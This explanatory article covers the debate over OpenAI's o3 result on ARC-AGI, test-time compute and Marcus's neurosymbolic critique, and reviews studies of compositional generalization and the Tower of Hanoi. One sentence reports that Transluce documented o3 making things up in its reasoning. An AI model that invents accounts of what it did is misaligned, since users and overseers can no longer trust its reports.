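# Gary Marcus and neurosymbolic critics on o3 and test-time compute

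## Why search over a language model's outputs might not generalize

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus at New York University, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do badly on cases unlike those in their training data. Scientific American describes him as one of the most vocal advocates of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with systems that follow explicit rules. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a language model that scored far above its predecessors on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and Marcus disputed what the score showed. Much of the dispute is about whether a system that tries many outputs of a language model and keeps one can solve kinds of problems the model was not trained on.

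A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can produce different answers. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and each token in it becomes input for later tokens. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. Developers can increase it by letting the model write a longer chain, or by having it write many separate chains, called samples, and selecting one answer from them.

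François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. The solver must work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new input, getting every cell right. In a simple puzzle, each example input might be a black grid with a closed green outline, and each output the same grid with the inside of the outline filled in yellow. The test input then has two outlines, both larger than any in the examples. Most people would fill both. The rule isn't stated in words and changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorized answers are of little use.

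### Copying binary numbers

Marcus's doubts go back to an experiment he published in 1998. He trained small feedforward networks to output the same binary number they were given, as he describes in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018). *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) specifies the task. Five input units and five output units hold the digits of a number from 0 to 31. The training examples are even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and the test examples are odd numbers, which end in 1. Marcus's networks copied the even numbers, including some absent from training, but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15 (01111), they produced 14 (01110).

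The error comes from how the network is trained. The standard method changes a connection's weight in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. The last input unit was at 0 in every training example, so the weights leading out of it never changed. The correct value for the last output unit was also always 0, so the network learned to give 0 there whatever the input. Marcus reports that training the network on odd numbers in another context did not help. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) explains that people who see a few examples copy the last digit easily because they treat it like the other four. He calls the region around the training examples, where such networks do well, the "training space".

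It is less clear how much this implies about language models. *Extrapolation in NLP* also reports that a convolutional network, which applies one set of weights at every digit position, does copy the odd numbers, because what it learns about the first four digits automatically applies to the fifth. The failure therefore occurs in networks that learn each position separately, and transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also reuse their weights across positions. The even numbers alone fit "copy four digits and write a 0" just as well as "copy everything". *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that people find the task easy because the identity function stands out to them, and that other tasks lack such an obvious match between input and output.

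Marcus claims that the pattern recurs in much larger networks, and the 1998 result illustrates this claim more than it proves it. The day after OpenAI's demonstration, he wrote in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo* that neural networks still tend to generalize better within their training distribution than outside it, and that he had seen nothing to suggest o3 had "remotely solved" this.

In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus contrasts the copying network with the equation y = 3x + 2. If x is 40 million, y is 120,000,002. No examples of large numbers are needed, because the rule applies to a variable and so holds for any value the variable takes. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus took three things from classical symbolic AI that he judged indispensable. One is operations over variables. Another is structured representation, so that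 "horse rides astronaut" systematically differs in meaning from "astronaut rides horse". The third is a database-like way of keeping individuals apart from kinds. He warned at the time that without it, systems would overgeneralize and assert false things about particular people and objects.

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, define neurosymbolic AI as combining the pattern recognition of neural networks with the explicit reasoning mechanisms of symbolic systems. They describe it as a family of frameworks with no single design. A footnote leaves open whether attaching a Python interpreter to a language model counts in the same way as attaching a logic solver, which matters a good deal for how to classify o3. They call the approach probably necessary for progress but not sufficient. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award, disagrees that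 it is necessary. Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake".

### Chollet's account of o3

OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, but Chollet, who had tested it, offered a conjecture in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. He described an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human text. Given a prompt, the model retrieves one and applies it. This works for familiar tasks, but a new ARC puzzle requires combining known parts into a new program, which earlier models could not do.

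Chollet proposed that o3 solves puzzles by searching over chains of thought. In his account, each chain is a candidate program, written in ordinary language, that lists the steps for solving the puzzle. The system explores many chains and backtracks from poor ones, presumably using a second model to score them as it goes. He compared this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that searches a tree of possible moves in chess or Go.

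Chollet named two weaknesses. First, o3's candidate solutions are instructions in words, which a computer cannot execute directly. An ARC solution written as code can be run on the example pairs and rejected if it gets one wrong, but a solution in words needs another model to evaluate it, and that evaluation may be wrong on unfamiliar material. Second, o3 in his account relied on reasoning examples that human experts had written and labelled, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining who had won.

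Despite the two weaknesses he identified, which some critics cite, Chollet thought the method basically worked. He called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 had fixed language models' inability to recombine what they know at test time.

### The argument and its arithmetic

Put together from these authors, the case against relying on search runs as follows.

1. A language model proposes solutions that lie close to its training data. Marcus has held this of neural networks since 1998, and Belle and Marcus repeat it under the heading of "distribution drift".
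2. Search only chooses among the proposals. Chollet would not accept this as it stands, because he thinks the search over chains is where new combinations come from. Marcus is not wholly committed to it either: his 2025 essay counts search among the techniques that reasoning models have borrowed from symbolic AI.
3. Where a learned model does the choosing, it too can fail on unfamiliar cases. This is Chollet's point about judging without execution.

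If all three hold, extra test-time compute should help a great deal on familiar kinds of problems and very little on new ones. Marcus reached a similar verdict on o3, that a mechanism can be effective in some domains and not in others. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, likewise wants symbolic knowledge instead of ever more computing power and chain-of-thought prompting.

The claim about choosing can be given numbers. Let p be the probability that a single sample contains a correct solution, and let the system draw N samples independently. All of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one is right, known as coverage, is

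1 − (1 − p)^N

Repeated sampling can make a rare success likely, but it barely helps when success is extremely rare. ARC Prize ran o3 with as many as 1,024 samples per puzzle. If each sample has a 0.1% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 1,024 is correct is about 64%. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, that falls to about 0.1%, and raising it to 50% would take about 693,000 samples, or roughly $3 million for one puzzle at the price ARC Prize estimated for o3.

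The system also has to recognize a correct candidate. Suppose p is 0.001 and exactly one of the 1,024 samples is right. A majority vote will almost certainly miss it. If a judging model accepts every correct solution and 1% of incorrect ones, it will accept about ten wrong answers along with the right one, and picking among those at random will succeed about one time in eleven. Running code on the example pairs would eliminate nearly all of the ten wrong answers. Chollet's point about execution is therefore stronger when correct solutions are rarer.

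For o3 itself, though, correct samples cannot usually have been extremely rare. It scored 75.7% with only six samples per puzzle, against 87.5% with 1,024, so p must have been fairly high on most of the puzzles. ARC Prize's token counts also work out at about 55,000 tokens per sample in both settings, so a large part of the computation went into the length of each chain. A longer chain can change p, but the coverage formula does not account for this because it takes p as given.

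### Combining familiar steps

Researchers can test whether p depends on resemblance to the training data if they control that data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, did this by training small language models from scratch on strings of letters. The two operations were moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet and shifting the whole string by one position. The models wrote out the intermediate steps as a chain of thought. On two-step combinations that had appeared in training, they got the full chain right 100% of the time. When the researchers trained them on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth, they got it right 0.01% of the time. When the test included an operation missing from training, they never got it right. On the new combination, the reasoning text was correct but the final answer was wrong.

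This result supports Marcus about as clearly as any result does, but it has limits, most of which Zhao and colleagues state themselves. The task is synthetic. The models trained from scratch had at most 3 billion parameters, although two larger existing models showed similar trends after fine-tuning on the same material. A network trained on only two operations and three ways of pairing them also has very little from which to learn pairing in general. And the models learned the unseen type of problem when it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

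Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ran a very similar test and got the opposite result. Their models first learned individual string functions. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. The models could then compute combinations that were not in the training data, including combinations of more than two functions. This ability carried over to a different task as long as the model already had the basic skills for it. Ordinary next-token training, the method Zhao and colleagues used, produced neither ability when applied to the same data. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since much of the difference may come from how the models were trained, though the starting models also differed.

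The main reply to the argument about search is that a solution can be new as a whole while each of its steps is familiar. The chance p that a sample is correct then depends on how reliably the model links the steps. If a solution has twenty steps and the model gets each one right half the time, p is 0.5^20, or about one in a million, and 1,024 samples are very unlikely to include a correct one. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, p is 12%, and six samples are more likely than not to include a correct solution, even though the solution is no more similar to the training data than before.

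In practice, models compose skills less evenly than the arithmetic suggests. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Models trained with reinforcement learning could handle more numbers than they had seen in training, as well as expressions with unfamiliar shapes. But they remained weak on expressions nested to the right, even when the depth of nesting was equal. A system that had the rule in Marcus's sense would do equally well whichever side the nesting was on.

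### Whether training extends a model's reach

Reinforcement learning is also how developers turn a base model, trained to predict text, into a reasoning model. If it only makes existing solutions more frequent, the reasoning model is still limited to solutions the base model could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that this was true of the methods in use at the time. They measured coverage, which they call pass@k, by drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one sample each, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained counterpart by about 9% at 128 samples.

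Yue and colleagues read the base model's chains of reasoning for 25 very hard problems it had answered correctly and found at least one sound chain for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Only distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, clearly extended what a model could solve.

The finding supports the view that this kind of training adds no new solutions. But it also means that plain sampling from an untuned model reached correct solutions to hard competition problems within a realistic number of attempts, so p was not hopelessly small for those problems. The training used answers that a program could check and no human-labelled reasoning, which weakens Chollet's worry about dependence on experts wherever such checks exist.

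Later work found conditions under which training raises the ceiling. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained for longer and report solving problems on which the base model failed however many attempts it had. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied tasks where a model acts, sees the result and acts again. Their trained models stayed ahead of the base models as the number of samples grew, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had seen on single-turn problems. The trained models were no better at individual steps overall. On a coding task, they chose the better action in the same situation in only 46.8% of cases, though this rose to 67.3% after an error. The base model assigned fairly high probability to the individual actions but very low probability to the complete successful sequences, as in the twenty-step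 calculation, with recovery from mistakes raising p.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such training can be hard to start with the most common method, which compares several attempts at one problem and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The coverage formula therefore applies during training too, with a much smaller N. With eight attempts and p = 0.001, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.8%.

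So several groups have had to give their models some initial help. Cai and colleagues provided a small number of worked solutions from a stronger model, for problems at the edge of their own models' ability, and average coverage at 256 samples rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training a model on programming tasks that it never solved at the start. The model was rewarded at first for passing some of the tests, and only later for passing all of them. After about 450 training steps with almost no success, its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

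Knowing the parts is often not enough for a model to learn to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to longer chains if the model had first seen some two-part examples, but achieved nothing if it had seen only single parts. The paper describes this result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on single insertions and deletions in data structures and found little or no gain on sequences that mixed the two. Training on the sequences improved performance on both the sequences and the single operations.

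Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes that the two camps have been studying models in different states. When a model's samples already include complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent, and the results look like those of Yue and colleagues. When a model has the component skills but almost never combines them, training can produce something new if a complete solution occasionally appears. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions that performed every component reliably still failed to improve because no complete solution appeared during training. Adding a modest number of worked examples of combining the components fixed this. Qu also cautions both camps that no finite number of samples can distinguish a solution with zero probability from one with a tiny probability.

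## The o3 result on ARC and the dispute over training data

OpenAI announced o3 in a live broadcast on 20 December 2024, and ARC Prize presented the ARC scores during it. ARC Prize had given o3 two sets of puzzles. The semi-private set has 100 puzzles, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished and uses to score commercial models. The public evaluation set has 400, which anyone can download. OpenAI chose the two levels of compute, six samples per puzzle and 1,024, and the higher used about 172 times as much as the lower. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) that, as she understands it, the system then returned the answer that most samples agreed on. ARC Prize currently lists these scores and costs:

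| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total cost | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 75.7% | $2,680 | $27 |
| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 87.5% | $456,000 | $4,560 |
| Public evaluation (400) | 6 | 82.8% | $66,772 | $167 |
| Public evaluation (400) | 1,024 | 91.5% | $760,000 | $1,900 |

The costs are estimates, and ARC Prize has repriced them twice, because o3 had no public price at the time of the test. In December 2024, Simon Willison, a software developer, recorded a cost of $6,677 for the public puzzles with six samples. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, which raised that figure tenfold. In December 2025 it switched to the o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens. The $66,772 in the table seems to be left over from March, because the 111 million tokens of that run would cost about $8,900 at the newer price.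 ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, so on the semi-private set o3 cost about five times as much as a person when it used six samples and about 900 times as much when it used 1,024.

The set has only 100 puzzles, so chance alone could move o3's score of 75.7% by about eight points either way, and Mitchell considers the set too small for strong conclusions. But o3's gain over OpenAI's earlier models was far larger than eight points, as o1-preview had scored 18% on the same set and GPT-4o had scored 5%.

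### What "trained on ARC" meant

The first version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, also includes 400 public training puzzles and 100 fully private ones. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, describe the training puzzles as easy. They are meant to demonstrate the format and let a system learn "core knowledge", notions such as objects, basic topology and simple whole-number arithmetic that children acquire by about the age of four. ARC Prize reused them for the same purpose in the benchmark's second version, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

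OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of this public training set, or 300 puzzles, and gave no further details. OpenAI staff later said that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had done no extra ARC-specific tuning on the final model. They did not say whether o3 had only read the puzzles and their solutions or had practised on them with reinforcement learning.

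None of the 300 puzzles counted towards the score. The scored puzzles are harder, and the designers gave every puzzle in the benchmark a different rule so that nobody could prepare for a particular one. The semi-private puzzles could have leaked, because ARC Prize had already sent them to companies' servers when testing earlier models. As a safeguard, Chollet and colleagues compare each system's semi-private and public scores and treat a gap of more than ten points as a sign of overfitting, or fitting particular examples too closely. For o3 the gap was seven points with six samples and four with 1,024.

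### Marcus's objections and the replies to them

Marcus published two posts over the next two days. In the first, he called the broadcast a carefully curated demo. OpenAI had chosen what to show, and almost nobody outside the company could try the model. He named Chollet and his partner as an "arguable exception". This exception matters a great deal for the ARC result because ARC Prize ran the test on its own puzzles and released the prompt and o3's attempts from the high-compute runs. The objection still applied to the other results in the broadcast until OpenAI released a version of o3 four months later.

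Marcus then pointed out that a test can be necessary for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do anything cognitive that a person can, without being sufficient for it. Chollet agreed. In the same report in which he called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough", he wrote that passing ARC does not amount to AGI and that he did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. Even with 1,024 samples, it failed to solve about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, some of them straightforward for people. Marcus quoted Chollet's passage about AGI at length and complained that o3's admirers had not read that far.

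Marcus next objected that o3 might work only on problems where developers can use data augmentation on a massive scale, enlarging a training set with generated or altered examples. He noted that almost everything in the broadcast was mathematics, coding or IQ-like puzzles, which are predictable enough for developers to generate examples in advance. Chollet wrote that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated synthetic ARC puzzles, and Mitchell had the same impression, though neither could inspect the training data. Results on a puzzle benchmark cannot settle Marcus's wider doubt about open-ended problems.

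A day later, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Marcus discussed how OpenAI had presented the result. He wrote that an average listener may have thought o3 took the test without preparation, seeing only a few sample items, as a person would. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added to the confusion by saying that the company had not targeted the test. Marcus argued that training on hundreds of examples is not comparable to what people need. He quoted Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who had hoped that models nearing AGI would no longer need training on a specific task.

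Defenders of the result answered that the training set exists to be trained on and that people also practise before they do most work well. Marcus granted that training on such sets is common in the field and that OpenAI's use of the test was "legit relative to the test's rules", but he objected to the impression OpenAI had left.

### The results missing from the graphs

Marcus also complained that graphs from OpenAI and from Chollet had left out rival systems and so made the advance look bigger than it was. He singled out work from Jacob Andreas's laboratory at MIT, which he placed halfway between o1 and o3. The published scores support him. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, report 47.5% on the semi-private set, and the midpoint between o1-preview and the six-sample o3 is 47%. Jeremy Berman's entry, the best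 earlier system on that leaderboard, had reached 53.6%. The six-sample o3 was 22 points ahead of it, compared with 58 ahead of o1-preview. Chollet's text, unlike his graph, mentioned that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could reach 81% on the private puzzles.

The MIT group's method, test-time training, briefly retrains a model on each puzzle before the model answers it. The software makes practice questions by hiding each of the puzzle's example outputs in turn, and makes more by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids. Training on these questions adjusts a small set of weights added to the model. The model then answers several transformed versions of the real question, and a vote decides between the answers. On the public evaluation set, this raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters from 18.3% to 47.1%. Starting from another team's model, the group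 reached 53.0%, and about 62% after adding a system that writes programs, compared with a human average of 60.2%.

Yet this work also weakens the complaint about o3's training. The MIT group had first fine-tuned its model on generated ARC-like puzzles, and before that the model solved none of the 80 puzzles in a trial set. When the group removed the flips and other transformations from the practice material, the model solved fewer than half as many puzzles. Data augmentation was therefore central to o3's rivals, while o3 was trained on 300 ordinary puzzles as part of a much larger training set. The MIT entry also scored 15 points lower on the semi-private set than on the public set, a gap larger than Chollet and colleagues' limit for overfitting. o3 did have an advantage in the comparison with o1-preview and GPT-4o, which ARC Prize had tested with plain prompts and which, as far as anyone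 has disclosed, had no deliberate ARC training.

Another omitted result, relevant to Chollet's point about execution, came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example pairs and kept those that fitted best. This method scored 43%, compared with 5% when GPT-4o answered directly, so running code clearly made search much more effective. But Chollet and colleagues estimated that the method would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, whereas o3 passed that mark with 1,024 chains of thought and, apparently, no code.

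### The missing control

The objection that has held up best is Marcus's argument that ARC Prize should have tested the same model without the ARC training. He credited the suggestion to the scientist Adan Becerra, and Chollet publicly agreed with it. ARC Prize wrote in its report that it had not tested such a model and so could not tell how much of the score was due to ARC data. The rules don't answer this objection, because they cover what developers may do, not how much it helps. o3 may have learned little more than the format from the 300 puzzles, or it may have learned methods that suit this style of puzzle and few others.

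Mitchell raised the same question in a footnote, but her main concern was that solvers were breaking the conditions that had drawn her to ARC. A solver was supposed to need almost no training on the domain, only a few examples per puzzle and, ideally, little computation. The 2024 competition winners had violated all three conditions, and o3 plainly violated the last. She at first described o3's method as brute force, but withdrew the term because a trained model generates the chains of thought, which makes the process closer to heuristic search, where learned judgement guides the exploration.

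She called o3's performance "quite amazing" but doubted that solving a puzzle proves a model understands the concept behind it. Her example was a neural network that had learned to play the video game Breakout very well. When researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, the network played much worse, so it had apparently learned particular arrangements of pixels and not the idea of a paddle. She proposed testing o3 on variations of puzzles it had solved and on the same concepts in other settings.

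### The released o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the ARC-AGI-1 semi-private set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort. It scored under 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. At medium effort, it returned answers for 93 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. At high effort, it returned 37 answers, of which 82% were correct. ARC Prize kept that figure off its leaderboard because the puzzles the model answered tended to be the easier ones.

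OpenAI said it had not directly trained the released o3 on ARC, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are public. The released model is the closest thing to the control Marcus had asked for, but it is a poor one because it also had less test-time compute, accepted images as well as text, and had been tuned for chat and other products. Any of these differences could have contributed to the drop from 76% to 53%.

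A model without direct ARC training did about as well as the best specialized systems of 2024 and nearly three times as well as o1-preview, so training on the public puzzles cannot explain all of the December jump. That training could explain some or all of the remaining 23 points, but no published experiment separates its effect from that of compute.

### Cowen, Marcus and the evidence from simple mistakes

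On the day of the release, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), "I think it is AGI, seriously." He dismissed benchmarks, saying he knew AGI when he saw it, and suggested that readers ask o3 many questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. In a follow-up the next day, partly reproduced in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he wrote that he did not mind if others declined to use the term. He accepted that simple questions could trick o3 but maintained that it did better than people on a vast range of topics.

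In *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*, Marcus replied that Cowen had ignored every existing definition of AGI and had not explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models had not. Marcus also listed errors that users had found within hours. Transluce, a company that studies models' reasoning, had documented many cases of o3 making things up. Colin Fraser, a frequent critic of language models, had measured o3's accuracy at about 87% on addition problems that ordinary software always gets right. Marcus describes the problems as "largish two digit integers", which probably means sums of two fairly long numbers.

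Cowen and Marcus disagreed largely about what "AGI" should mean. Cowen judged o3 by how many things it does well, while Marcus judged it by whether it is reliable. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor quoted in Willison (2025), took a position between them, using the term "Jagged AGI" for a system that is superhuman in many areas and unreliable in others. Marcus accepted the description and attributed the unevenness to how far tasks were from the training data, his longstanding explanation for neural networks' failures.

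Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had attacked this kind of evidence earlier in 2025. In January 2020 Marcus had published easy problems that GPT-2 failed, and GPT-3 later solved most of them. Marcus then listed 15 that GPT-3 failed, and GPT-4 solved most of those. Marcus's latest examples came from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4o. Todd gave similar requests to o1, a reasoning model available for $20 a month. GPT-4o had left several US states out of a table sorted by income, but o1 listed all 50. Todd conceded that o1's figures probably still contained mistakes and that Marcus was right that AI agents did not yet work well.

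Todd's record counts against treating any particular mistake as a lasting limit. It is less damaging to the claim that each new model will have some failures of its own, and Marcus could say the record supports that claim. But that claim is much weaker, because it does not predict which tasks models will remain unable to do.

Addition shows how such a case can develop. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues gave models 100 sums at every length from one to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Without code, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew. When Gemini could run code, most of its errors disappeared. Among the remaining models, many mistakes came from misaligning the digits. Others came from carrying, and these looked like independent random slips with about the same probability each. A model that occasionally slips while carrying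 differs from Marcus's 1998 network, which had never learned the rule for the last digit. Newer models have also improved at the related task of multiplication. In a June 2026 update to *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal check, GPT-5.5 and two other models got every answer right, including a product of two nine-digit numbers that no model had solved in May 2025.

### Whether correct answers rested on the intended rules

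Mitchell's group used the released o3 to study her question about abstraction. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". The researchers asked the models for the rule behind each puzzle as well as the output grid. They sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples.

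Using medium effort and Python, with the grids written as numbers, o3 got 75.6% of the outputs right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct outputs came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, where the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of the grid, Claude found the least frequent numbers and returned the second smallest of them, which happened to give the right grid. The numbers are only codes for colours, so such a rule would fail if someone assigned the codes differently.

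The gap between 27% and 7% is inexact, partly because people saw pictures while the models received numbers, which makes numerical shortcuts more likely. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the human rules behind correct answers, and they did not test o3 at high effort. The rule a model stated may not be the one it used, although rule and output agreed in over 90% of the cases they checked. Most of o3's correct answers came with the intended rule. When the models received images instead, accuracy understated their grasp of the rules, since o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%.

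Beger and colleagues also ran a small experiment directly relevant to the training dispute, replacing the ten digits in the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?" while leaving every rule unchanged. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, fell by about 14 points in each of two runs, from 77.2% to 63.2% and from 80.8% to 67.1%. They attribute the drop to overfitting from training on ARC, though some of it could come from the symbols being harder for the model to process. Either way, the model seems to benefit from the familiar format, but it still solved well over half of the puzzles without it.

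In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles on the same concepts, with ten test grids each to make a lucky shortcut less likely to pass. The best openly available model they tested got 63.5% of the individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If errors fell at random, a model with 63.5% accuracy would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The models therefore seem to have found a dependable rule for some puzzles and a partial rule, or none, for many others. Mondorf and colleagues also found that, inside the models, puzzles clustered by the operation they required, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the rules and scenes were quite different. The clusters followed these operations much more than the spatial concepts ConceptARC was designed to test.

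## The Tower of Hanoi and the argument over tools

Unlike an ARC puzzle, where the solver has to find the rule, the Tower of Hanoi has simple rules and a well-known solution. A model that fails at it therefore either never learned the procedure or cannot carry it out reliably. Marcus and his critics disagree about which explains the failures, and about what to conclude if a model succeeds once it can run code.

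The puzzle has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disc at a time, always from the top of a stack, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The goal is to get the whole stack onto the third peg. The usual solution is recursive, which means that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller copies of it. To move n discs, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc to the third peg, then move the n − 1 discs on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 and M(1) = 1, which gives

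M(n) = 2^n − 1

The largest disc cannot reach the third peg until all the others are on the spare one, so five discs take at least 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. The procedure is the same at every size, much like the equation y = 3x + 2 that Marcus uses to illustrate a rule over variables.

### Apple's experiment

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. They chose puzzles because they could raise the difficulty without changing the rules and check every move with a simulator. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, with and without long reasoning, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. They drew 25 samples at each puzzle size and generally allowed up to 64,000 tokens. The models had to write out the full list of moves and could not run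 code.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and beyond a certain puzzle size the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, but the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight. As they approached that point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help, which is surprising because following given steps should take much less work than discovering them.

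Length alone does not explain which puzzles the models failed. Claude could produce about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs. In River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross in a small boat, it went wrong after about four moves, even with only three pairs, a case that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing examples are rare on the web, so the models' training data may have included few of them.

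In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" and said it strengthened the argument about training data he had been making since 1998. He concluded that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms, which is hard to dispute, since a few lines of ordinary code solve the puzzle every time. He also warned that a model which succeeds with four discs may lead people to think it has a general solution. Whether he is right about that depends on why the models fail.

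### Occasional slips and lost positions

A solver who knows the procedure perfectly but sometimes slips will also fail on long puzzles. If slips are independent and each move is 99.9% accurate, the chances multiply as in the earlier twenty-step example, and the chance of an error-free run is 97% with five discs, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. A grader who accepts only perfect runs will see a steep decline even though the solver is equally good at every move. Failure on a long puzzle may therefore reflect unreliable execution rather than ignorance of the procedure.

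However, the Apple results do not fit a constant error rate. With eight discs, the first error typically came at around move 40. A solver with 99.9% accuracy per move would have only a 4% chance of making an error by then. A solver that made an error about once every 40 moves would fail more than half of its five-disc puzzles, but Claude solved almost all of them. Accuracy per move must therefore have fallen as the puzzle grew. Random token sampling was not the main cause of the failures either. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, it collapsed at eight discs, whereas with random sampling it solved 18.2% of those puzzles.

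A more likely cause is that the model loses track of the discs' positions, which it has to work out from a growing list of earlier moves. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports that on tasks with an exact chain of steps, leading models become less accurate as their written reasoning gets longer, with a threshold at roughly 19 to 31 steps. It attributes this to a limit on how much exact information a model can track. If that is right, the models may well have learned the procedure, but using more test-time compute for a longer chain of thought would make them less accurate.

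### The replies to Apple

One reply was that the models had run out of output tokens. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus, cites a replication in which a model stopped partway "to avoid making this too long". But at about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve discs, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before that. An eight-disc solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Stopping early would also have left a correct but unfinished list of moves, whereas these lists contained errors early on. Output limits can explain failures on the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all sizes above twelve discs.

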